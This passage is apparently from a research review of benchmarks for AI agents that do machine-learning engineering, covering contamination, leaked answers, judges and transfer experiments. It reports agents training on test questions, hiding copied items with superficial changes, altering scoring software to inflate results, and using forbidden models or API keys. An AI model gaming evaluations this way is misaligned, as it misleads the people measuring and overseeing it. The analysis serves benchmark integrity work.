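The two tests for memorisation described earlier found no sign that it had raised GPT-4o's scores, but neither rules out that effect. In the first, GPT-4o did no better in contests it was more familiar with, but the most discussed contests may also be the hardest, which could hide a benefit of memorisation.

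The second test, which used rewritten descriptions, was too imprecise to rule out a real effect. The 95% interval for the drop in GPT-4o's medal rate is about −2.2 to 2.4 percentage points. A drop of 2.4 points would mean that more than a quarter of GPT-4o's medals came from recognising the contest. The test also left the data files unchanged, so a model might still have recognised a contest from its column names.

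The plagiarism check compares short sequences of code and ignores the names of variables and functions, so an agent can't avoid detection just by renaming them. No medal-winning submission exceeded the 60% similarity limit. But an agent that remembers which type of model won a contest can write its own code for it, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this is difficult to detect.

### Answers left in the supplied files

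Faulty test sets have done more visible damage than memorisation. The leaderboard page that OpenAI maintains lists four contests in which the supplied files give away the answers:

| Contest | What gives the answers away |
|---|---|
| Recognising gestures | Files supplied with the test recordings contain the labels |
| Locating a smartphone | Log files make a perfect score trivial |
| Finding structures in kidney images | Files supplied with the test images make a near-perfect score trivial |
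| Predicting which requests for a free pizza succeed | One column names the person who gave the pizza, if known |

At least two of these leaks probably come from how Chan and colleagues rebuilt the test sets. The gesture and kidney test sets consist of old training examples, which came with their answers, and some of the accompanying files seem to have stayed in place.

An agent could use the pizza column without meaning to cheat, because standard methods for choosing inputs tend to select a column that predicts the answer almost perfectly. A careful engineer would realise that nobody knows the giver's name before someone gives a pizza, and would drop the column. On this contest, MLE-bench gives a higher score to an agent that misses the problem and keeps the column.

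The listed leaks can't explain all of the top entry's lead. Disarray, which uses leaked labels, won medals in about 58 of the 75 contests. Even if four of those medals came from the leaks, it would have won medals in 76.5% of the other 71 contests. MLEvolve, the best entry without a leakage mark, won 46 medals, so it can't have won medals in more than 64.8% of those 71. LoongFlow, the other marked entry near the top, is only one medal ahead of MLEvolve, which the leaks could easily explain. There may also be leaks that nobody has listed.

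In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes a rule of "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would include leakage checks and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks. On MLE-bench, the second score would take very little work because every leaderboard entry already has grading reports. OpenAI has instead postponed all repairs until the next version to avoid invalidating existing results, and new entrants must still include the faulty contests in their scores. This keeps old and new scores comparable, but entrants can still exploit the leaks until then.

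### Test questions in the training data on PostTrainBench

Every agent that Rank and colleagues studied seemed to understand the rule against training on test data, but several broke it. In one round of new evaluations, an automated judge raised 23 contamination flags against five agents. Twelve of those flags were for the 84 runs by Claude Opus 4.6, the top scorer. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came second, had none.

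The most common violation was loading the test set and training on it. MiniMax M2.5 trained on ten copies of all 448 questions in GPQA, the science test, and wrote in a code comment that the aim was to overfit. Other agents put test questions into scripts that were supposed to produce synthetic examples. Opus 4.6 labelled some of its examples as exact copies of test items, and in one case it made superficial changes that hid the copying.

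Some contamination looks more like carelessness. On Hugging Face, the "train" split of BFCL, a function-calling test, contains the test questions. GPT-5.1 Codex Max often failed to notice this, so it trained on the test in the runs mentioned earlier. An agent that compared the split with the test would see the problem in seconds. Checking a download before using it is part of data discovery, so it seems fair that agents lose points for this mistake.

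Contamination can also be indirect. Opus 4.6 trained a model on CodeFeedback-Filtered-Instruction, a public collection of programming questions that includes problems derived from the HumanEval programming test. A script that downloads such a collection need not mention HumanEval, so an agent can break the rule without knowing it, and a judge can miss the violation.

Rank and colleagues also count it as a violation when an agent tailors data to the test. Opus 4.6 looked up which function-calling questions its model had failed and wrote training examples for those failures. Kimi K2.5 read the grading criteria for the health test and wrote examples to match them. These violations are less clear, because the rules allow agents to view the questions and test their models without limit. If the medical classifier keeps missing emergencies that don't involve chest pain, finding more examples of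 them is good practice, whereas writing a close paraphrase of question 70 is contamination. Much of what an agent might do falls between those two, and the rules don't define where contamination begins.

### Do better agents cheat more?

Rank and colleagues note that their best agent, Opus 4.6, was also the most frequent violator and suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways around the rules, but their results give this little support. Opus 4.6 was flagged at a rate of 14%. Kimi K2.5, which scored only 10.3 on the benchmark, cheated on four different tests. It attempted each of the 28 tasks once, so four violations would already give it the same rate. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored nearly as well as Opus 4.6 and had no flags.

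They also note that Opus 4.6 never contaminated its training data when working on SmolLM3, and suggest that it may choose when to cheat based on how easy a model seems to train. But if 12 flags were spread at random across 84 runs, at least one of the four base models would have none about 10% of the time, so the pattern doesn't show that the agent was being selective.

Eight of Opus 4.6's 12 flags came on HumanEval. The agent ran that test 12 times, three for each base model, and the three runs with SmolLM3 drew no flags. If each flag belongs to a different run, the judge flagged eight of the other nine. HumanEval dates from 2021 and has been widely copied, so the agent may have been able to write out some of the problems from memory. If so, cutting off its internet access wouldn't have prevented the violations.

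### Rules about models, keys and scoring

Agents also broke the rules in ways other than training on the test. In early trials with simpler instructions, an agent running in Codex altered the scoring software to inflate its results, and Claude downloaded an official assistant model instead of training the base model. Rank and colleagues then rewrote the instructions and added the judge. Kimi K2.5 later submitted an official assistant model anyway, after its own attempts at training had produced garbage, and explained what it had done in a note in its script.

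GPT-5.1 Codex Max broke the rule against using the OpenAI key to make training data. About two and a half hours into a run on creative writing, it noted that this was not allowed and switched to public datasets. The models it trained kept producing garbled text. Around the seventh hour, it considered using OpenAI's service to write a few hundred examples, then did so without mentioning the rule again. Rank and colleagues think the rule had probably dropped out of the model's context. If they're right, this risk is specific to long runs, and repeating the rules at intervals might be an easy way to reduce it.

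In another run, Gemini 3 Pro trained SmolLM3 with the wrong chat template. It then changed a setting in the finished model so that the scoring script would apply a template other than the intended one, and disclosed this in its final message.

The judge's instructions cover only whether the agent trained on test data or used a forbidden model, not the rules about the OpenAI key and the chat templates. An agent can therefore break either of those rules without being flagged, so the 23 contamination flags are not a count of all the broken rules.

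### How a flag changes the score

A flagged run receives the base model's score, so a flag lowers an agent's score most on the tests where training helps most. On function calling, one flag in Opus 4.6's 12 runs would lower its overall score by nearly half a point, compared with about 0.06 points on the AIME mathematics problems. An agent caught cheating on AIME scores almost as well as one that trains honestly and gets a typical result.

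The penalties can be large enough to affect the ranking. Opus 4.6 averaged 24.7% on HumanEval. If eight of its 12 runs counted as untrained, at about 12.8% each, the other four must have averaged around 48%. If all 12 runs had been clean and reached that level, its overall score would have been about 2.5 points higher, which is more than its lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro. This estimate is rough because three of the four clean runs used SmolLM3, which may respond better to training on programming. Still, it suggests that Opus 4.6's score of 23.2 reflects both how well it trains models and how often it follows the rules. Publishing the average of the clean runs alongside the violation rate would separate the two.

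It also means that an agent's score can change even if the agent doesn't. A stricter judge would reset more runs, and a clearer rule on tailored data could add or remove flags. For an agent that attempts each task only once, a single extra flag on function calling could lower the score by about 1.4 points. The conference version of *PostTrainBench* by Rank and colleagues gives 27.9% for the best agent, up from 23.2% in the earlier paper, with the official assistants still at 51.1%. GPT-5.5's official score, given earlier, belongs to version 1.1 of the rules. Scores from different versions can be safely compared only if the same judge assessed both sets of runs under the same rules.

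### Remedies and what they cost

No single remedy deals with every kind of leak. The table gives a rough assessment of five of them.

| Remedy | Training on the test set itself | Reworded copies of test questions | Test questions inside another dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| A judge that reads the code | Usually finds it | Sometimes finds them | Finds them only if it knows or checks the dataset |
| A filter for exact matches | Removes it | Misses them | Removes only unchanged questions |
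| Blocked websites | Helps only if the agent has no other copy | No effect | Helps only if the list includes that dataset |
| A frozen, screened copy of permitted data, with no internet | Helps only if the agent has no other copy | No effect | Removes whatever the screening finds |
| Fresh test questions | Makes it nearly useless | Makes them nearly useless | Makes them nearly useless |

The main advantage of an automated judge is that it leaves the agent free to search anywhere, but its verdicts are less dependable. When Chan and colleagues ran their log checker on medal-winning submissions, it flagged 14.1% of those by o1-preview for containing predictions written by hand. People reviewed the flags and found that all of them were wrong. The checker used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and newer judges are surely better. But Rank and colleagues, whose judge runs on GPT-5.1 Codex, also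 warn that it may produce false positives and false negatives, and they describe only one of the flags against GPT-5.3 Codex as substantive.

The judge's instructions on PostTrainBench add to the uncertainty. They forbid any data whose overlap with the test is unclear, but they also require the judge to clear a run if the arguments against contamination outweigh those for it. An unfamiliar dataset that is probably clean could fail under the first instruction and pass under the second. A person can easily check 23 flags, but finding the violations that the judge missed is much more work, because someone would have to read the runs it cleared.

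Overlap checks examine the training data instead of the code. In DataMaster, Du and colleagues store a hash of each test item, a short fingerprint computed from its text, and remove any training example with the same hash. This is fast, but it misses copies that differ by even one character. They also record the address, time and hash of every outside download so someone can trace a suspicious example later.

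They then audited 7,479 training examples that DataMaster had found for GPQA. They found no exact or near matches with the test, and only 0.08% to 1.06% of three- to five-word phrases appeared in both. One would expect that much overlap between two collections of science questions that share some terminology. The audit is good evidence that DataMaster didn't copy GPQA, the test on which Du and colleagues report beating the official assistant. However, it covers only one of the seven tests. DataMaster's gain was nearly three times as large on HumanEval, where Opus 4.6 also had most of its flags. Phrase matching would also miss translated or thoroughly reworded questions.

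DataMaster also blocks benchmark pages, discussions of the contests, and addresses that contain the names of test sets. Blocking is easy and would stop many accidental downloads, but a list of names can't cover every dataset derived from a test. Blocking would help even less on PostTrainBench, because agents can reach the test questions through the scoring files on their own machine. The organisers could move the scoring to another computer that returns only a number. Agents then couldn't copy the questions from those files, but they also couldn't read their models' wrong answers, which is one of the most useful things an honest agent does.

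A frozen copy of permitted datasets makes runs repeatable because every agent sees the same files, whenever it is run, and the organisers have to screen them only once. The copy restricts an agent only if the agent can't get data from anywhere else. In the runs with downloaded datasets described earlier, agents could still use the internet, so the copies saved them time but didn't remove any source of leaks.

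The main drawback of a frozen copy is that it removes the need for part of the skill that an open-data benchmark is supposed to test. Somebody has already decided which datasets to include, so an agent that would have thought to look for a helpline's records can't show it if they aren't there. The loss depends on the size of the collection. An agent given 50 well-chosen datasets only has to select among them, while one given a copy of a large part of Hugging Face would still have to search, but storing and screening that much data would be a huge job. A compromise would be to include a few thousand datasets, most of them irrelevant or bad, which would keep much of the searching and judging without using the open web.

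Fresh test questions are the most thorough remedy, because training on the old ones no longer helps much. LLMEval-Fair (Zhang, 2025) draws a new test for each evaluation from a private bank of 220,000 graduate-level questions. PostTrainBench could let agents keep using the current tests during a run, then test the resulting models on new questions of the same kind. This would also remove the advantage of picking a model version that scored best on the current tests by luck.

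New questions take a lot of work to produce, however, and outsiders can't check a private question bank for mistakes. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 software problems, and only 500 made it into the final set. According to Ganhotra, OpenAI released that set in August 2024 and retired it about 18 months later, in February 2026. Some new questions are written anyway, such as each year's AIME problems, but a set that small gives a very noisy score.

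Fresh questions also guard against a leak that no check on the agent can find. The base models may have been trained on some of the tests before the agent received the models. Subtracting the base model's score doesn't necessarily solve this, because further training might bring out answers that the model had stored but couldn't yet use. Measuring the effect requires two copies of a model that differ only in whether they were trained on the test. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, built such pairs from small Qwen and Gemma models. For one model in each pair, they added five copies of test questions to the training text, taken from a programming test and from GSM8K, the school mathematics test that PostTrainBench uses. They then compared the two models before and after post-training. PostTrainBench has no clean copies of its four base models,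 so nobody can tell how much of an agent's gain on its older tests comes from answers the base model had already stored.

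## Whether training or tuning on one kind of task helps on the other

A direct way to check whether getting better at one kind of task helps an agent on the other is to train a single model on one kind and test it on both. Comparing different agents on two benchmarks can't show this, because the agents differ in many ways at once. In 2026 several groups trained models on one kind of task and reported large gains, but mostly on benchmarks of that kind.

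### RSI-Dojo's training on post-training tasks

Gao and colleagues trained two open models to post-train other models. They first built RSI-Dojo, a collection of 281 post-training tasks. An automated pipeline found 547 candidates in three years of papers from seven conferences and in the evaluation platform InspectAI, and got 315 of them working. It then dropped tasks with unreliable scoring and tasks on which GPT-5-mini and the much weaker Qwen3-4B-Base scored within ten points of each other, since these leave an agent little room to improve a model.

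Frontier models then attempted the tasks using the AutoTrainess tools and extra advice about common mistakes, with up to five hours per run. Gao and colleagues discarded runs in which the agent cheated, showed any of several bad habits or failed to improve the target model. They kept 324 sessions, split them into 1,240 training examples and fine-tuned both models on these.

Web search was off during these sessions, and the researchers had already downloaded suitable datasets for each task. They did the same for the PostTrainBench runs described earlier. The agents therefore learned to choose among datasets on a disk, not to find them, and the test measured the same skill.

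| | Qwen3.5-9B before | After | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PostTrainBench score | 7.72 | 16.46 | 13.08 | 29.95 |
| Tasks with a completed training run, out of 28 | 10 | 24 | 15 | 28 |
| Tasks with a final improvement, out of 28 | 1 | 15 | 11 | 26 |
| Training attempts that raised the score | 2 of 13 | 29 of 247 | 17 of 68 | 61 of 175 |

The larger model's 29.95 is level with the 29.52 that GLM-5.2, a far bigger model, scored in the same set-up.

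### Better data or more reliable runs?

PostTrainBench never scores a trained model below its base model, so tasks without an improvement add nothing to the gain. If all 28 tasks had equal weight, an agent's gain over the untrained base models' 7.53 would be

gain = share of tasks improved × average gain on those tasks

For the 35B model, this gives 5.55 = 11/28 × 14.1 before training and 22.42 = 26/28 × 24.1 afterwards. If the trained agent had improved 26 tasks by the pre-training average of 14.1 points, it would have scored about 20.7. By that estimate, improving more tasks accounts for 45% of the rise from 13.08 to 29.95. Using the post-training average instead raises the figure to 77%. Both estimates are rough because the tasks don't have equal weight.

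Many of the additional improvements came from completing a training run at all. The original model did this on only 15 tasks, so it had never done so on at least 11 of the 26 tasks that the trained agent improved.

But completing a run doesn't always improve the model. *Trains but Doesn't Learn* (Ding and Zhan, 2026) describes runs in which the loss falls and no error is reported, yet the finished model is no better than the base. The trained 9B agent seems to have had this problem often, since it completed training on 24 tasks but improved only 15. It also made 19 times as many training attempts as before without a higher success rate, so its progress seems to come from better execution and persistence. The 35B agent's success rate rose from 25% to 35%, so better decisions about data are a more plausible explanation for some of its progress.

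In a comparison of five agents, the trained 35B model came first on graduate-level science and second on school mathematics and health advice, all subjects with many tasks in RSI-Dojo. It was weak on competition mathematics and creative writing. Gao and colleagues explain that few sessions on hard mathematics had produced an improvement worth keeping, and that large gains in writing often need a bigger teacher model, which none of the retained sessions used. These results are some evidence that the agent learned which datasets suit which subjects, but it may equally have learned the right answer formats for those subjects. Gao and colleagues also don't describe a filter for overlap with PostTrainBench's seven tests, so some of the training tasks could closely resemble those tests.

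A comparison of filters on PostTrainBench Lite suggests format matters a lot. The 35B model scored 53.3 when its training sessions had to pass both the check for bad habits and the check for improvement, and 30.7 when they had to pass only the first. More than half of that difference came from function calling, which depends heavily on format.

One way to separate the explanations would be to give the original 35B model a working training script and see how much of the gap that closes. Gao and colleagues didn't try this. They also report no test on a benchmark with supplied data, so their results don't show whether the same training would help the model win more Kaggle medals.

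### Generated research tasks that come with data

Cai, Saeidi and Behl (2026), in *ML-AutoResearch*, had GPT-5 invent the training tasks. It proposed 1,000 research topics, each with a task and a dataset name. The pipeline then searched Hugging Face for the closest real dataset and discarded the topic if nothing was close enough. GPT-5 saw a few rows of the data, then wrote a basic solution and a scoring script.

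To check each task, GPT-5 tried to solve it. If something broke, it either repaired its code using the error message or started again. The choice was random, because an agent can get stuck on a bad design by always repairing and throws away useful work by always restarting. 555 tasks worked. They aren't all easy, since GPT-5 never beat the basic solution on 195 of them.

Cai and colleagues collected about 34,000 attempts by GPT-5 and trained small Qwen models on the best 17,000. Tasks that need data come with a dataset as well as starter code. GPT-5 had found these datasets with the search tool while building the tasks, and the Qwen models' training did not include that search.

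The table shows average scores over three evaluation runs. MLGym and MLAgentBench both ask agents to improve an existing solution to a machine-learning problem.

| Model | MLGym before | MLGym after | MLAgentBench before | MLAgentBench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.911 | 0.963 | 0.000 | 0.101 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.892 | 0.973 | 0.044 | 0.215 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.929 | 0.984 | 0.126 | 0.420 |

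All six scores rose, which is more convincing than any single gain. But scores on MLAgentBench vary a lot between runs. The 8B model's score rose by 0.17, but its standard deviation after training was 0.21. Cai and colleagues also report gains on AutoResearch, in which an agent tunes the training of a small language model. They call these results out-of-domain generalisation, and the tests do differ from the training tasks in subject and format. But the agent always starts from someone else's working solution, so the tests don't measure transfer to tasks where it must find its own data.

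### Agents trained on Kaggle-style tasks

Two projects trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the same model that Gao and colleagues used, on Kaggle-style tasks instead.

In *Frontis-MA1*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built 5,758 tasks, nearly all from Kaggle datasets and contests, and left out any contest in MLE-bench. About 87% of the tasks are classification or regression problems. The researchers trained a model to draft a program, improve one, debug one and combine two. A scaffold selects which of these operations to apply to which program.

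*MLExpert* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trained the model to run the whole project itself, first on 636 sessions by stronger models and then by reinforcement learning with a reward after every experiment. A crash earns −1, a valid entry below the medal line earns about −0.4, a bronze or silver earns 1, and a gold earns 2. The reward is adjusted slightly for doing better or worse than the previous entry.

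| Test | Frontis-MA1 before | After | MLExpert before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-Bench Lite, medal rate (%) | 39.4 | 60.6 | 37.9 | 72.7 |
| NatureBench Lite, published results matched, out of 10 | 5 | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| NatureBench Lite, beaten by over 10%, out of 10 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| PostTrainBench | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

In NatureBench, agents try to match results from papers in Nature journals using supplied data. MLExpert also improved on 10 of 12 tasks that involve redesigning one part of an algorithm. In another test, it designed a scaffold for a small OpenAI model, which then solved 43.7% of unseen AIME problems, compared with 23.3% when the original Qwen model designed the scaffold. Practice on Kaggle tasks evidently helps on other kinds of tasks, but none of these tests requires the agent to look for training data.

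*Sage-A1.5* (2026) reports a similar result for a general 35B model whose training included Kaggle-style tasks. The model's medal rate on MLE-Bench Lite was 65.2%, compared with 43.9% for its predecessor. The paper doesn't include tests on PostTrainBench. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to synthetic tasks and mainly examines transfer between scaffolds, not between data conditions.

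*Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a much larger model trained on both prediction tasks and post-training tasks. The model beat about 90% of human entrants on MLE-Bench Lite. A very high PostTrainBench score from such a model wouldn't show transfer, because it had practised both kinds of task.

Some of the training on Kaggle tasks would probably help on PostTrainBench. MLExpert's medal rate rose from 37.9% to 47.0% after a first stage of training on ordinary coding and tool use, before it saw any machine-learning sessions. That stage provided about a quarter of the total gain, and such general skills should be useful on almost any long task. Similarly, in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), a model trained on office work improved on two software-engineering benchmarks without training on any software tasks.

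But the original Qwen model fails in different ways on the two benchmarks. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, it already produced a valid entry in 89% of Kaggle attempts, so most of Frontis-MA1's additional medals must have come from better solutions. On PostTrainBench, it completed a training run on only 54% of tasks. It struggled there with training language models, which an agent that mostly practises classification and regression may seldom do. Kaggle training could make it much better at validation and ensembling without fixing this weakness.

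### What scaffolds add as models improve

Developers can also tune the scaffold without changing the model. Brilliantov and colleagues tested how much this improves performance on machine-learning engineering tasks when the model, hardware and time are the same. Their baseline, Malena, is a single coding session with a few simple tools and a prompt to continue whenever the agent stops early.

Letting the model open files and run commands made by far the largest difference. Once it could do that, four search strategies gave much the same results. Adding agents didn't help either. On 14 contests, a single agent won medals in 55.7% of attempts, three agents working in parallel in 52.4%, and three agents that could message each other in 33.3%.

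Brilliantov and colleagues compared Malena with four published scaffolds on 30 contests. With GLM-5.2, Malena won medals in 62.5% of attempts and the best of the others in 47.1%. A specialised scaffold beat Malena only with Gemma 4 31B, the smallest model in that comparison, and the confidence intervals overlapped. This fits the idea that better models can do what scaffolds used to do for them, although a result from one small model is weak evidence of a trend. Although Malena is simple, it cost about $12 per run in model fees with GLM-5.2, six times as much as one of the other scaffolds, because it keeps rereading its own history.

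Yang and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about scaffolds. Their specialised scaffold beat Claude Code or Codex with all four models they tried:

| Model | General scaffold, medal rate (%) | Specialised scaffold, medal rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 59.1 | 62.1 |
| MiniMax M3 | 54.5 | 59.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 59.1 | 66.7 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 45.5 | 50.0 |

With 22 contests, each medal adds 4.5 points, so three of these four leads are one medal or less. The general scaffolds' scores all match whole numbers of medals, which suggests that each comes from a single run. With GLM-5.2, the specialised scaffold also beat a smaller share of human entrants than Claude Code did. Du, Shi and colleagues found mixed results too. Their scaffold won one more medal than Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, one fewer than Claude Code with GLM-5.3, and the same number with Kimi K3. For strong models on Kaggle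 tasks, the choice between a good general scaffold and a specialised one now seems to matter little.

That conclusion may not carry over to PostTrainBench. Rank and colleagues found that companies' own scaffolds consistently beat OpenCode there with the same model, though many of these comparisons rest on single runs. Brilliantov and colleagues built Malena on OpenCode, so the same basic software did badly in one setting and very well in the other. The models and versions differed, and Malena's prompt to continue may have helped, since agents on PostTrainBench often stopped too early.

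A scaffold's advice can also go out of date. *Humanize MLE Agents* (2026) studies this "harness staleness" in three custom scaffolds and notes that OpenAI recommends rewriting an agent's instructions and skills when moving to a new model.

Researchers have rarely tried a scaffold designed for one kind of benchmark on the other. Brilliantov and colleagues used MLE-bench and NatureBench, which both supply data. *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Agentic Science* (2026) reports that ML-Master 2.0 first gathered lessons from 407 Kaggle contests. The DataMaster comparison includes ML-Master 2.0's scores on both benchmarks tested there, but the doubts about its PostTrainBench score make it poor evidence. Yang and colleagues' strongest scaffold also draws on lessons from past contests, but they report no PostTrainBench score for it.

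### Training on each kind and testing on both

The missing experiment would train one copy of a model on tasks with supplied data and another on open-data tasks, then test both on both kinds of benchmark. Existing studies cover two of the four combinations of training and test tasks, and they use the same starting model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

| Training | MLE-Bench Lite, medal rate (%) | PostTrainBench score |
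|---|---|---|
| None | 37.9 to 42.4, depending on scaffold | 13.08 |
| Kaggle-style tasks | 60.6 (Frontis-MA1), 72.7 (MLExpert) | Missing |
| Post-training tasks | Missing | 29.95 (RSI-Dojo) |

The two empty cells would show whether training on one kind of task helps on the other. The results in the filled cells aren't fully comparable, because the studies used different scaffolds, hardware and amounts of training. Both Kaggle projects also used reinforcement learning, while RSI-Dojo didn't. RSI-Dojo's training tasks weren't fully open-data, because the datasets were already on disk. A fully open-data version would have to let the agent search for data during training as well as in the test.

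*MLToolBench* (2026) tested an original 35B model and four trained versions of it on an outside benchmark, giving all five the same tools, settings, hardware and five-hour budget. A transfer experiment could keep conditions equal in the same way, using one general scaffold and allowing ten hours per task on both benchmarks. The two copies of the model should also learn from the same teacher model and receive the same amount of training.

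It would need a third copy trained only on ordinary coding, because any practice at long tasks may raise both scores. Let K, P and C be the PostTrainBench scores of the copies trained on Kaggle tasks, post-training tasks and coding. The share of the specific benefit that transfers is then

(K − C) / (P − C)

Suppose the original model scores 13 and the three copies score K = 21, P = 30 and C = 18. Kaggle training would add eight points, five of which would come from any coding practice. The transferred share would be (K − C)/(P − C) = 3/12, or a quarter. The same calculation on MLE-Bench Lite, with the roles reversed, would measure transfer in the other direction, and the two shares needn't be equal.

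Even this design would mix skill at data work with skill at training language models. A third test could separate them by repeating the PostTrainBench tasks with a dataset supplied for each. Ding and Zhan's benchmark already has roughly this form, since a customer supplies the data and the agent must deliver a fine-tuned model. If the copy trained on post-training tasks lost its lead over the Kaggle copy once both had good data, its advantage would lie in data work, whereas if it kept the lead, its advantage would lie in training language models.

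The cost is moderate. At ten hours per task, one pass through both benchmarks takes up to 500 GPU hours, so testing the original model and three trained copies three times each would take up to 6,000. That would cost up to about $18,000 at the price implied by Rank and colleagues' estimate, plus the cost of training the copies and running the agents. Filling one missing cell would be much cheaper. Yang and colleagues have released Frontis-MA1's weights, and one pass through PostTrainBench costs at most about $840 in GPU time. But Frontis-MA1 learned four fixed operations, so it might need a special adapter, as it did for NatureBench. MLExpert would be a better candidate because it already works in Claude Code. Its medal rate there was 69.7%, compared with 42.4% for the original model.
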